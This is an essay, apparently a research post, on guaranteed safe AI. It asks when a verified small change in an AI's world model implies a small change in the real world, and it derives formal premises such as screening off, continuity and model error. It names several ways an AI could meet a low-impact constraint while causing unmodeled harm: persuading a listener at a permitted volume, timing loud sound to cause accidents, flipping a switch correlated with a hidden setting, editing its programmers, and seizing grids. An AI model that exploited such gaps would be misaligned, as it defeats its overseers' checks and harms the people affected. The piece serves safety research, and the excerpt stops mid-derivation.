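# When does a small change in an AI's world model mean a small change in the real world?

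## What is inferred from a small change in a model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers would deploy an AI system only with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world, ideally a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and set out the structure that its members share. The paper criticizes current practice for relying on testing, in which developers try a finite number of inputs and fix what goes wrong, so some failures stay hidden. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A proof can cover every situation at once, but only if somebody has first described those situations mathematically, which is much of the difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety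 by design among its research directions, and notes that formal models of how an AI affects its environment "remain challenging to construct".

Nobody expects such a model to contain everything. Some proposals therefore limit how much the AI may change the variables in the model, in the hope that the rest of the world will then change little too, but this does not follow from the proof.

### The three parts, and a puddle

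A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, using the world model to predict the effects of the AI's actions.

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a self-driving car. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, described by the road layout, the weather, the other vehicles and people nearby, and how they might behave. The specification is a set of rules, such as "do not hit anyone". The verifier looks for a proof that the driving software follows the rules in all those scenarios or, failing that, an upper bound on the probability that it breaks one.

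Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because some uncertainties are too deep for anyone to put a single probability on them. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair $(\pi, m)$, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The real world is not part of this definition, so the guarantee carries over to it only as far as $m$ is accurate.

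*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. On the road, it may still drive through puddles without slowing down and soak people on the sidewalk. Driving fast through puddles is optimal if the goal is a short trip and nothing in the model marks splashing as undesirable, so the software has not malfunctioned. Designers can add a rule about puddles, but Saisubramanian and colleagues think it infeasible to anticipate every such side effect at design time.

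The problem gets worse as the AI's job gets broader. Suppose the specification for a chatbot is that it never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be enormously detailed. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Designers could use a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against it.

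### Limiting change in general

One way out is to stop listing harms and limit change as such. The classic statement of the case is Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia with extensive coverage of AI alignment. It pictures the universe as a large collection of variables, only some of which people would mind an AI disturbing. Saying which ones is a complicated question about human values. A list of dangerous variables is also a blacklist: if the AI later gains the ability to affect something that the list omits, the list gives no protection. An AI that disturbs as little as possible while doing its task would not need the list. The hope is that "few side effects" is a simpler idea than "no bad side effects", and so easier to define or to train. (Arbital is frank that nobody had found the simple definition.)

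A requirement of this kind is a low-impact constraint. It needs a baseline, meaning a course of events to compare the AI's effects with, such as the AI doing nothing. It also needs a measure of distance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several, and the one closest to a formal world model uses a long list of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write $\phi_i(s)$ for the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ if the AI acts, and $s_t^b$ for the baseline state at the same time. The impact is then

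$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \left|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s_t^b)\right|\right],$$

the expected size of the largest deviation in any feature. The features have to be coarse, because every action whatsoever rearranges atoms. A low-impact constraint requires $D$ to stay below some small number $\varepsilon$. A verifier can check that, at least in principle. But the formula contains the listed features and nothing else.

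David Dalrymple, a lead author of the framework paper, proposed a constraint of this sort in 2023. He suggested that when a system scores its candidate plans, the score should penalize divergence of the world's trajectory from the status quo, in which no powerful AI takes any action. He reasoned that the easiest plan to find might involve an unacceptable amount of power-seeking and control over variables unrelated to the task. For example, without the penalty, a system's best plan for supplying clean water might begin with taking over the electricity grid. With the penalty, that plan would score badly even if nobody had written a rule about electricity grids.

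Dalrymple pointed out that the penalty also rewards the AI for seizing control of irrelevant things to keep them on their status-quo course. Arbital describes a worse case, in which the AI edits its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. Dalrymple proposed that the world model treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, with a range of possible behaviors and no probabilities attached. The AI's surest way to keep the worst-case divergence small is then to leave people alone. He did not say how to measure the divergence, and one reader objected that any useful plan has butterfly effects, so the penalty would somehow have to allow those and still forbid propaganda.

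Some comparisons with a baseline cover only harms that have been defined. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives a sample specification that also compares the AI with doing nothing. It requires that the probability that someone is harmed who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing stay below one in ten thousand. (The May 2026 revision of the thesis (Ammann) changed much of the program but kept comparisons of this kind.) To use that specification, somebody has to define "harmed" within the model. The divergence penalty is attractive because it requires no such definition and so would also cover harms that nobody managed to define.

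### Eighty decibels

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), Dalrymple, posting as davidad, proposed a conjecture called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that there is some set of human-understandable features of the world model such that keeping all of them near zero makes it highly probable that humanity survives. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated, but the conjecture is still a very clear example of the step from model to world, because it infers the survival of humanity, which is mostly outside the model, from features inside it.

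Dalrymple's illustration is that you can know next to nothing about music and still be confident that your hearing is safe, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread.

This claim is well supported for hearing. A normal conversation is around 60 decibels, and damage becomes possible from about 80. A common guideline for workplace noise allows eight hours a day at 85 decibels and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that, which leaves 15 minutes at 100. The same rule would allow about 25 hours at 80 decibels, which is longer than a day. So the limit protects even a listener who never takes the headphones off, and nobody needs to know what they are playing.

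The example has the structure that a low-impact constraint needs. Suppose an AI controls the headphones and the world model contains the sound level at the ear. That level is a boundary variable: a modeled variable through which the designers expect the AI to act on everything outside the model. The cells of the inner ear are unmodeled variables, features of the real world that the model leaves out. The sound level screens off the AI from those cells if, once you know the level over time, learning what the AI actually played tells you nothing more about the damage. That is roughly true. (Only roughly, because ears are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and noise guidelines use a weighted decibel scale for that reason.)

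If the AI can talk, it can read out a weather forecast at 60 decibels or, at the same volume, persuade the listener to hand their savings to a stranger. Sound level is the only variable in the model, so in the model these are the same event, 20 decibels under the limit. But the second may cost the listener everything they own. The sound level does not screen off the AI from what the listener comes to believe and do, because even when you know the level, knowing what the AI said would help you predict both.

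The words are a bypass route, a causal path from the AI to an unmodeled variable that avoids the boundary variables. They avoid the boundary variable only in the sense that the model's number for loudness does not record them. The words and the loudness reach the same eardrum through the same air, so an inspector could not find a second channel by tracing wires. Any model that summarizes a rich signal with a few numbers can have the same problem.

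A stricter limit does not help either. Persuasion does not depend on loudness, so lowering the cap from 80 decibels to 60 leaves the AI as persuasive as before. The cap reduces persuasion only when the listener can no longer make out the words, and by then the AI is useless as a speaker. In the formula above, making $\varepsilon$ smaller shrinks the effects that run through the modeled features but not the ones that bypass them.

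A catch-all is more likely to work for the puddle. How much water lands on a pedestrian depends mostly on where the car is and how fast it is going, and any serious world model for driving contains both. A limit on speed close to pedestrians would therefore limit splashing too, even if the designers had never thought about water. Proponents of a catch-all want it to prevent unforeseen effects like this, and sometimes it would.

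Adding the words to the model would fix this particular problem in the headphone example, but we would then have to define a "small change" in text. "Sell" and "don't sell" differ by one short word but mean opposite things.

Dalrymple used the example to make a modest claim. According to Kolly and Segerie, he was optimistic about finding constraints that keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better comes along. They add that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky because the AI would have so much influence in that time. A shorter period reduces what can go wrong, but an AI could still have a persuasive conversation with someone within it.

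### Where the catch-all has to do its work

Two statements in the framework paper seem to conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. They then write that the model need not be a "complete" model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context in which the AI is used.

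An ordinary specification creates no conflict. If the specification is "no hearing damage", the sound level is relevant, but the model can leave out the listener's savings because they are irrelevant.

A catch-all is different, because it stands in for something like "no serious harm of any kind". If we take the specification to be the constraint itself, that the modeled variables stay within $\varepsilon$ of the baseline, then the model trivially covers everything relevant and the verifier can produce a proof, but the proof doesn't cover the savings. If we take the specification to be the constraint's purpose, then the savings are relevant, along with everything else anyone might turn out to care about, and only a complete model would meet the requirement.

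A low-impact constraint might fill either of two gaps. In the first, the model contains a variable, but the designers cannot say which changes in it would be bad. Limiting all changes is then sensible and requires no inference beyond the model. Arbital's discussion mostly concerns this case, since it imagines a distance measure covering whatever the AI's own model contains, down to the atoms if necessary. In the second, the variable is missing from the model, so the requirement to model all relevant effects has already failed. A catch-all constraint is then the designers' only option, because they cannot directly bound what they have not represented, but it is harder to justify because it relies on an inference from the model to something outside it.

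Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. They suggest modeling people by a set of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every one of them. If the modeled listener might do anything after hearing the AI, no one can prove that the AI has small effects, so it isn't deployed. That is the right way to fail, and davidad expected failures of his plan to happen like this, before deployment, rather than as catastrophes afterward. But the method works for the listener because someone included the listener in the model. A variable that nobody listed has no range of behaviors to check, and Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the mathematics of such ranges does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

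The framework paper also offers a more general defense, which is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the real world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right for the variables in the model. It is much less clear for the variables outside it, because a list of what the designers modeled doesn't include what they assumed about everything else. For a low-impact constraint to protect the outside variables, the designers have to assume at least that the AI affects them only through the boundary variables, and that small changes in the boundary variables cause only small changes in them.

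## Which premises make the inference valid?

The catch-all is older than guaranteed safe AI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied features, so many that "the AI cannot have a large impact without disrupting most of those details". That claim is logically equivalent to the inference that an AI that disrupts few of the details has a small impact, so it doesn't help us tell when the inference would fail. To find out, we have to split it into claims about how the AI's influence spreads.

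The mathematics is short, and each step is a standard result in probability theory or causal inference. The papers that supply them are mostly about other subjects, such as privacy and data compression, and none combines the steps for this purpose.

Let $A$ be the AI's policy, which is $a$ if the AI acts and $0$ under the baseline. Let $B$ and $U$ be the full histories of the boundary variables and the unmodeled variables over some fixed period. $P_a$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities when the AI acts and under the baseline. Let $K_a(u \mid b)$ be the probability that $U = u$ given that $B = b$ when the AI acts, and $K_0(u \mid b)$ the same probability under the baseline. $K$ describes how the rest of the world responds to the boundary variables.

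The verifier shows that $P_a(B)$ and $P_0(B)$ are close. The designers want to conclude that $P_a(U)$ and $P_0(U)$ are close.

$B$ screens off $A$ from $U$ exactly when $K_a = K_0$, which means that the same boundary values have the same consequences whether or not the AI produced them. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the example of a gas at thermal equilibrium, where the temperature screens off well-separated chunks from each other. Once you know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about the molecules in another.

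### Boundary variables that rarely change

*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) defines total variation distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here, $\mathrm{TV}(B)$ is the total variation distance between $P_a(B)$ and $P_0(B)$, and $\mathrm{TV}(U)$ is the distance between $P_a(U)$ and $P_0(U)$.

Suppose that $B$ screens off $A$ from $U$, and write $K$ for the common response. Then

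$$P_a(U=u)=\sum_b P_a(B=b)\,K(u\mid b), \qquad P_0(U=u)=\sum_b P_0(B=b)\,K(u\mid b).$$

The two formulas differ only in the distribution of $B$. Now consider the pair $(B, U)$. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) proves both of the facts needed. If you extend two distributions of $B$ to distributions of the pair by attaching the same response, the distance between them stays exactly the same. If you then forget $B$ and keep only $U$, the distance cannot grow, because every event about $U$ alone was already an event about the pair. Hence

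$$\mathrm{TV}(U) \le \mathrm{TV}(B).$$

This is the data-processing inequality for total variation. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) explains that applying the same function, even a random one, to two random variables cannot move them further apart.

The inequality does not assume that the response is continuous. It holds even if a difference of a tenth of a decibel determines whether someone lives or dies. Suppose $\mathrm{TV}(B) = 0.01$. Then the outcomes with and without the AI can be paired so that $B$ is identical in 99 percent of the pairs. Identical boundary values get identical responses, so only the remaining 1 percent can contribute any difference in $U$.

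The true change is often smaller. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the Dobrushin coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the largest fraction of the distance that a response can preserve. If the most extreme change in $B$ could alter the probability of any event in $U$ by at most 0.3, the coefficient is 0.3, and a change of 0.01 in $B$ changes $U$ by at most 0.003.

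Screening off will rarely be perfect. The leak $\delta$ measures the failure:

$$\delta = \max_b \, \mathrm{TV}\big(K_a(\cdot\mid b),\, K_0(\cdot\mid b)\big).$$

In words, fix a value of the boundary variables, compare what follows from it with the AI and without, and take the worst case. To include the leak in the bound, imagine a hybrid world in which $B$ behaves as it does with the AI but everything else responds as it does under the baseline. The hybrid differs from the baseline by at most $\mathrm{TV}(B)$, by the argument above, and from the world with the AI by at most $\delta$. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

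$$\mathrm{TV}(U) \le \mathrm{TV}(B) + \delta.$$

*Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) proves a slightly stronger version, for the pair $(B,U)$ rather than $U$ alone, and adds that the distance is at most 1.

In the headphone example, $\mathrm{TV}(B) = 0$ for the forecast and the persuasive speech, so the leak makes up the whole bound. If the chance that the listener gives away their savings is zero without the speech and 40 percent with it, $\delta$ is at least 0.4.

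### Boundary variables that shift a little every time

Total variation distance measures how often the boundary variables change, but not by how much. Suppose the headphones would play at exactly 60 decibels without the AI and exactly 60.1 decibels with it. This change is small, but the probability that the level is above 60.05 decibels goes from 0 to 1, so $\mathrm{TV}(B) = 1$ and the bound doesn't rule anything out.

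(Natural noise can rescue it. If the level would fluctuate anyway along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 decibels, shifting the curve by 0.1 decibels gives a total variation distance of only about 0.008.)

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If each distribution is a heap of sand, it is the average distance the sand has to move to turn one heap into the other, under the plan that makes this average smallest. For the headphones, the distance is 0.1 decibels. *Pathwise stability of Wasserstein contractive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the formal definition and notes that, where the distance is finite, it obeys the usual rules for distances, including the triangle inequality.

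A small Wasserstein distance in $B$ limits the change in $U$ only if the response is continuous. The premise needed is that for some finite $L$, the Lipschitz constant, the responses to any two boundary values $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

$$W\big(K(\cdot\mid b),\,K(\cdot\mid b')\big) \le L\, d(b,b'),$$

where $W$ is Wasserstein distance and $d$ is the distance between the values. Take the most economical plan for turning $P_0(B)$ into $P_a(B)$. It matches each boundary value with another one nearby. Each matched pair produces responses at most $L$ times as far apart as the pair itself, and averaging over the plan gives

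$$W(U) \le L\, W(B),$$

a result that *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) states as a lemma.

In the example of the car and the puddle, let $B$ be the car's speed near pedestrians and $U$ the amount of water that lands on them, and suppose each extra kilometer per hour adds at most 0.2 liters. Then $L = 0.2$, and if the AI changes the speed by 1 kilometer per hour on average, $U$ changes by at most 0.2 liters on average. For a catch-all to work, everything else that the designers failed to think about must have a modest $L$ too. $L$ is also defined for a fixed period and can grow as the period gets longer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that this constant is central to how prediction errors build up over several steps.

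It would be easy to read continuity as a substitute for screening off, but the derivation used the same $K$ with and without the AI. If the responses differ, a leak term comes back. *Propagation of Chaos for Nonlinear Markov Chains* (2026) proves the two inequalities that are needed, one for different responses to the same input and one for the same response to different inputs, and together they give

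$$W(U) \le \delta_W + L\,W(B),$$

where $\delta_W$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the two responses at the same boundary value. A small $L$ shrinks only the second term.

### Errors in the model

So far $W(B)$ has been the real change in the boundary variables. The verifier computes the change in the model. Suppose it proves that the modeled change is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the model's predictions about $B$ are off by at most $\eta$ both with the AI and under the baseline. To get from the real world with the AI to the real baseline, go from the real world to the model ($\eta$), across the model ($\varepsilon$), and back out to reality ($\eta$ again). The triangle inequality gives a real change of at most $\varepsilon + 2\eta$, so with perfect screening off

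$$W(U) \le L(\varepsilon + 2\eta).$$

If the constraint limits the modeled change in the car's speed to 1 kilometer per hour, and the model can be wrong by 2 kilometers per hour, the bound on the soaking rises from 0.2 liters to 1 liter. Model error accounts for 0.8 liters of that, which would remain even with a constraint of $\varepsilon = 0$. So beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by improving the model than by tightening the constraint.

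The factor of 2 is pessimistic. If the model underestimates speed by 2 kilometers per hour in both cases, the errors cancel and the true change is still 1 kilometer per hour. The factor is needed because the errors could also go in opposite directions, which is plausible when the AI steers the world into situations that the modelers had little data on. Errors about the baseline are also hard to catch once the AI is running, because the baseline then consists of events that didn't happen.

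Under the AI, $\eta$ includes any mistake about what the AI itself will do. This matters if developers know the AI only by its behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, showed that observing a competent agent gives only a range for what it might do after its environment changes, and proved that this range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, such as knowledge of the causal structure behind the agent's decisions.

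Proponents of guaranteed safety have always acknowledged model error in some form. Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple's plan as requiring a set of world models large enough that reality is not too distant from it, and $\eta$ quantifies "not too distant". Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a different kind of error, in which the model is sometimes simply wrong. If that happens with probability at most $p$ per step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$, which is about 90 percent for $p = 0.001$ and 100 steps. Their most ambitious route to an accurate model is to verify formally that it is a sound abstraction of physics, which means roughly that it allows for everything the detailed physics could do to the modeled variables. This verification would address $\eta$ but not the leak.

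### A switch with no bypass route

Finding no bypass routes is not enough to establish screening off and set $\delta = 0$, as a small example shows.

Let $B$ be a switch with two positions, 0 and 1. A fair coin decides a hidden setting $C$, which is outside the model. Normally, the switch always matches $C$. The unmodeled outcome is $U = B \text{ xor } C$, so $U$ is 1 if the switch and the setting differ and 0 if they agree. The AI flips the switch.

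| Hidden setting $C$ | $B$ without the AI | $U$ without the AI | $B$ with the AI | $U$ with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With or without the AI, the switch is in each position half the time. Its distribution is unchanged, so $\mathrm{TV}(B)$ and $W(B)$ are both zero. But the AI changes $U$ from never happening to always happening, and all of its influence on $U$ passes through the switch.

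For example, a company could sell half its self-driving cars in countries that drive on the left and half in countries that drive on the right. The world model tracks the share of cars on each side of the road but not which country each car is in. If an AI moved every car to the other side, the share would stay at one half, but every car would be in the path of oncoming traffic.

The leak bound still holds here. When the switch is at 1, $U$ is certainly 0 without the AI and certainly 1 with it, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound correctly allows the worst case. The error was to infer $\delta = 0$ from the absence of a bypass route. A physical check would not have revealed this error. If the engineer clamps the switch at 1 and turns the AI on and off, $U$ doesn't change, because it then depends only on $C$. $\delta$, however, compares cases in which $B$ happens to take the same value, and those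 cases can differ in ways that the AI didn't cause.

Textbooks on causality call $B$ a collider because it is a common effect of two causes, the AI's action and the hidden setting $U$. Once you know the value of a collider, learning about one of its causes gives you information about the other. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a hospital that admits people with either of two unrelated diseases. Among its patients, those who have one disease are less likely to have the other, because the first already explains why they are there. Similarly, if the switch is at 1, the hidden setting must be 1 if the AI was off and 0 if it was on. So the AI's action gives you information about $U$ that the switch alone does not.

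Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) identify the missing premises in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*. They study a treatment that affects an outcome through a mediator. Here, the treatment is the AI's action, the outcome is $U$ and the mediator is $B$. Full mediation means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator, so there is no bypass route. They prove that the mediator screens off the treatment from the outcome if and only if there is full mediation and no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. The theorem assumes that the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, that it affects the mediator, and that no two causal paths exactly cancel each other out.

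Medical statisticians have faced the same gap with surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes that take years to observe. Prentice observed in 1989 that if a treatment works entirely through the surrogate, then once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the real outcome. Huber and colleagues point out that this also requires the surrogate to be unconfounded and the treatment to be randomly assigned.

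*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses almost the same switch to test measures of causal strength. One variable copies another, and both feed into an xor, so the output is always 0. Several established measures then assign zero strength to the link from the copy to the output, even though cutting that link would make the output vary. The paper also considers two independent fair coins feeding an xor. Changing one coin doesn't affect the statistics of the output, although that coin completely determines the output once the other coin's value is fixed.

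The case of independent coins matters for AI because it shows that the ordinary world need not contain a hidden common cause. The AI can create one just by observing something that the model leaves out. Suppose the headphones would normally be loud half the time, at moments unrelated to anything else. An AI that can tell where the listener is could keep the same share of loud and quiet minutes, all under 80 decibels, but schedule the loud ones for when the listener steps off a curb. Every resulting accident would happen because the sound drowned out the traffic, so the harm would pass through the boundary variable even though that variable's distribution has not changed.

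### Two ways to repair the switch

One fix is to add the common cause to the model. If the boundary variables are the switch and the hidden setting, the two always agree without the AI and always disagree when it is present, so $\mathrm{TV}(B)$ is 1 and the verifier rejects the AI. This works well for a common cause that somebody has thought of, such as the country a car is in, but it doesn't solve the original problem that nobody can list everything the model omits.

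The other repair changes what the constraint compares. Instead of comparing the distribution of $B$ with and without the AI, ask in each individual case whether $B$ differs from what it would have been in that same case had the AI done nothing. Write $B_a$ and $B_0$ for the two values, and require

$$\Pr(B_a \ne B_0) \le \varepsilon.$$

If there is no bypass route, the unmodeled variables $U$ depend only on $B$ and on circumstances that the AI cannot otherwise affect. Those circumstances are the same in both halves of the comparison, so $U$ is the same whenever $B_a = B_0$ and changes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Total variation distance never exceeds the probability that two paired variables differ, so $\mathrm{TV}(U) \le \varepsilon$. *Independent finite approximations for Bayesian nonparametric inference* (2020) uses this well-known fact about total variation throughout.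 The bound holds even if there are hidden common causes. For the switch, $B_a$ and $B_0$ always differ, so the constraint rules it out.

The inference also has a version for small shifts. If the average distance between $B_a$ and $B_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the average change in $U$ is at most $L\varepsilon$. This requires $L$ to bound the change in $U$ per unit of distance in every set of hidden circumstances, which is a stronger premise than a smooth response on average. The impact measure $D$ from Naiff and Goel's review can be read this way, as an average over pairs of states, if the two states in each pair share the same hidden circumstances.

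Comparing case by case, though, can make a trivial action count as high impact. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins by that one vote. In a case-by-case comparison, the breakfast changed who governs. Armstrong and Levinstein think it shouldn't count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung an election that close. They therefore compare probabilities and count only changes that somebody could have predicted beforehand. Naiff and Goel take the same view of chaotic effects on the weather.

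This seems sensible for its intended purpose, because an AI that must never alter the weather on any future day cannot do anything. But if we judge the AI by changes in the distribution of $B$, we excuse both the breakfast and the switch, because both change individual cases without changing the overall statistics. The changes to the switch correlate with something outside the model, while the effects of the breakfast presumably do not, and this difference does not show up in the modeled variables.

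### Distances and rare harms

If the model is perfect and screening off nearly holds, with $\mathrm{TV}(B) = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.002$, then no event outside the model can change in probability by more than 0.012. This is a strong guarantee for an event that happens half the time. But a harm that would otherwise have a probability of 0.0001 could still become 121 times as likely, with a probability of 0.0121.

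An AI could come close to that limit. To do so, it would have to bring about, one time in a hundred, a boundary state that never occurs otherwise and in which the harm is certain. The leak could account for most of the remaining risk. Dalrymple's sample specification for Safeguarded AI uses a threshold of one in ten thousand. To keep the added risk below that threshold, the sum of $\mathrm{TV}(B)$ and $\delta$ would have to stay below 0.0001.

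A small overall total variation distance also doesn't guarantee similar behavior in rare emergencies. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* includes a lemma showing that the distance can grow by a factor of at most $2/\Pr(E)$ when you look only at cases in which some event $E$ occurs. If the overall distance is 0.01 and the event is a fire with probability 0.001, the lemma gives a limit of 20, which rules nothing out because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The AI could behave completely differently in every fire, and this would account for at most 0.001 of the overall distance, or a tenth of it.

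The total variation distance limits the change in expected loss only if the loss is bounded. The average of any bounded quantity changes by at most twice its largest absolute value times the distance, as *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* also shows. With losses of up to a billion dollars and a distance of 0.012, the expected loss rises by at most 24 million dollars. Limiting how many times likelier the AI can make any event would protect better against rare harms. Privacy researchers use bounds of this type, for example in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017).

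A different problem with Wasserstein distance is that it can be small even when a change crosses an important threshold. Suppose an AI runs a dam, and its decisions raise a river downstream by 1 centimeter. The response is continuous, and the Wasserstein change in the river's level is 1 centimeter. But if the water was half a centimeter below the top of the levee, the town floods. A bound on Wasserstein distance limits the change in what people care about only if what they care about depends continuously on $U$. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this condition explicit for an agent's reward. If the reward is itself Lipschitz, the change in expected reward has a bound proportional to the reward's Lipschitz constant.

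Some distances don't carry over at all. Armstrong and Levinstein divide possible worlds into cells according to the values of their billions of variables, and one of the measures they suggest is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. Imagine a million equally likely cells, and an AI that confines the world to half of them. Each cell's probability changes by one in a million, so the measure registers almost nothing. Yet the event "the world is in the surviving half" has gone from 50 percent to certain, and a total variation distance would have registered 0.5. With billions of variables there are vastly more cells, nearly all of them extremely improbable with or without the AI, so this measure can stay tiny while a great deal changes. (They offer it as one option among several and say that softer versions could work too.)

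### The premises

A developer who wants to infer a small change in the unmodeled world from a small change in the model therefore has to defend these premises:

1. No bypass route. Every causal path from the AI to the unmodeled variables runs through the boundary variables.
2. No hidden common cause. Nothing outside the model influences both the boundary variables and the unmodeled ones, including through an AI that observes it and reacts. Together with the first premise, this gives screening off. A constraint that compares case by case can do without it.
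3. Continuity. The unmodeled variables respond to the boundary variables with a Lipschitz constant small enough to make $L(\varepsilon + 2\eta)$ a useful number. A developer who can show that $\mathrm{TV}(B)$ is small doesn't need this premise.
4. A matching measure of distance. The constraint uses a distance for which one of the bounds holds, and a small value of that distance in $U$ rules out the harms that people care about, rare ones included.
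5. A correct model of the boundary variables. Its predictions about $B$ are within a known and small $\eta$ of the truth, both with the AI and under the baseline.

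## Can any set of variables separate an AI from the rest of the world?

A developer who wants the boundary variables to screen off the AI from everything else could look for variables that enclose the AI, so that all its influence has to cross them. The developer could also, without enclosing the AI, track so many different quantities that any large change would have to alter at least one of them.

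A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates part of a system from the rest. In a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once you know the values of the variables in the blanket, the rest of the graph gives you no further information about the variable inside. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, trace the concept to Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 for statistical inference.

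Suppose an AI opens and shuts the gate of a dam. The gate and the rain both affect the level of the river downstream. A high river floods cellars, and heavy rain also floods them directly. The graph has four nodes:

$$\text{gate} \rightarrow \text{river} \leftarrow \text{rain}, \qquad \text{river} \rightarrow \text{cellars} \leftarrow \text{rain}.$$

The blanket of the gate is the river and the rain. The rain is needed even though the gate acts on the cellars only through the river. Suppose you know only that the river is high. If the gate is shut, the water must have come from the rain, so the cellars are probably wet. If the gate is open, the water may have come from the reservoir, and the cellars may be dry. So you can still learn something about the cellars from the position of the gate. The river is a collider, like the switch in the earlier example, and the rule includes the other causes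 of each effect to deal with colliders.

The rule finds a blanket in any graph of this kind, but it can only return variables that somebody drew.

### Inputs and outputs

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a version for living systems, whose boundaries are only approximate and have to last. His examples include cell membranes, fences and national borders. He divides the world at each time $t$ into an interior $V_t$, an environment $E_t$, and a boundary with two halves. The interior mostly controls the active half, $O_t$ (for outputs), and the environment mostly controls the passive half, $S_t$ (for senses). For a person, the interior might be the brain, the environment their surroundings, the active half their speech and movement, and the passive half their eyes and ears.

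If the boundary is perfect, the interior affects the environment only through the outputs, and the environment affects the interior only through the senses. Critch measures the leakage in each direction:

$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big(V_{t+1},O_{t+1};\,E_t \mid V_t,O_t,S_t\big),$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big(S_{t+1},E_{t+1};\,V_t \mid O_t,S_t,E_t\big).$$

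$I$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable from another when you already know the variables after the bar. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much you can learn from the environment about the interior's next state and outputs beyond what you already know from the interior and its boundary. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction.

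Critch wanted AI systems to respect people's boundaries, but his definitions also work with an AI in the interior. Exfiltration then measures how much information leaves the AI by routes that bypass the boundary. Suppose the AI in the headphones tosses a coin to choose between the weather forecast and the persuasive speech. If $O$ is the complete sound wave, exfiltration is zero, because someone who has the recording can't predict the listener's next thoughts any better by inspecting the AI. If $O$ is only the loudness, exfiltration is 1 bit, because the listener's next thoughts reveal how the coin fell. Critch's four parts describe the whole world without compression, so his boundary corresponds to the complete sound wave, whereas a world model's boundary usually corresponds to the loudness.

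Mutual information does not capture influence that never varies. If the AI gives the persuasive speech every time, exfiltration is zero even when $O$ is only the loudness, because there is no uncertainty about what the interior will do. To detect this influence, we have to calculate exfiltration over a mixture of worlds, some with the AI running and some without.

Dividing the boundary into inputs and outputs has a useful consequence for the bounds in the previous section. Let $O$, $S$ and $E$ now stand for complete histories. Suppose that both leaks are zero, that no random shock hits both sides at once, and that the AI starts out knowing nothing about the particular environment it is in. The probability of a history then splits into two factors:

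$$\Pr(O,S,E) = f_\pi(O,S)\; g(O,S,E).$$

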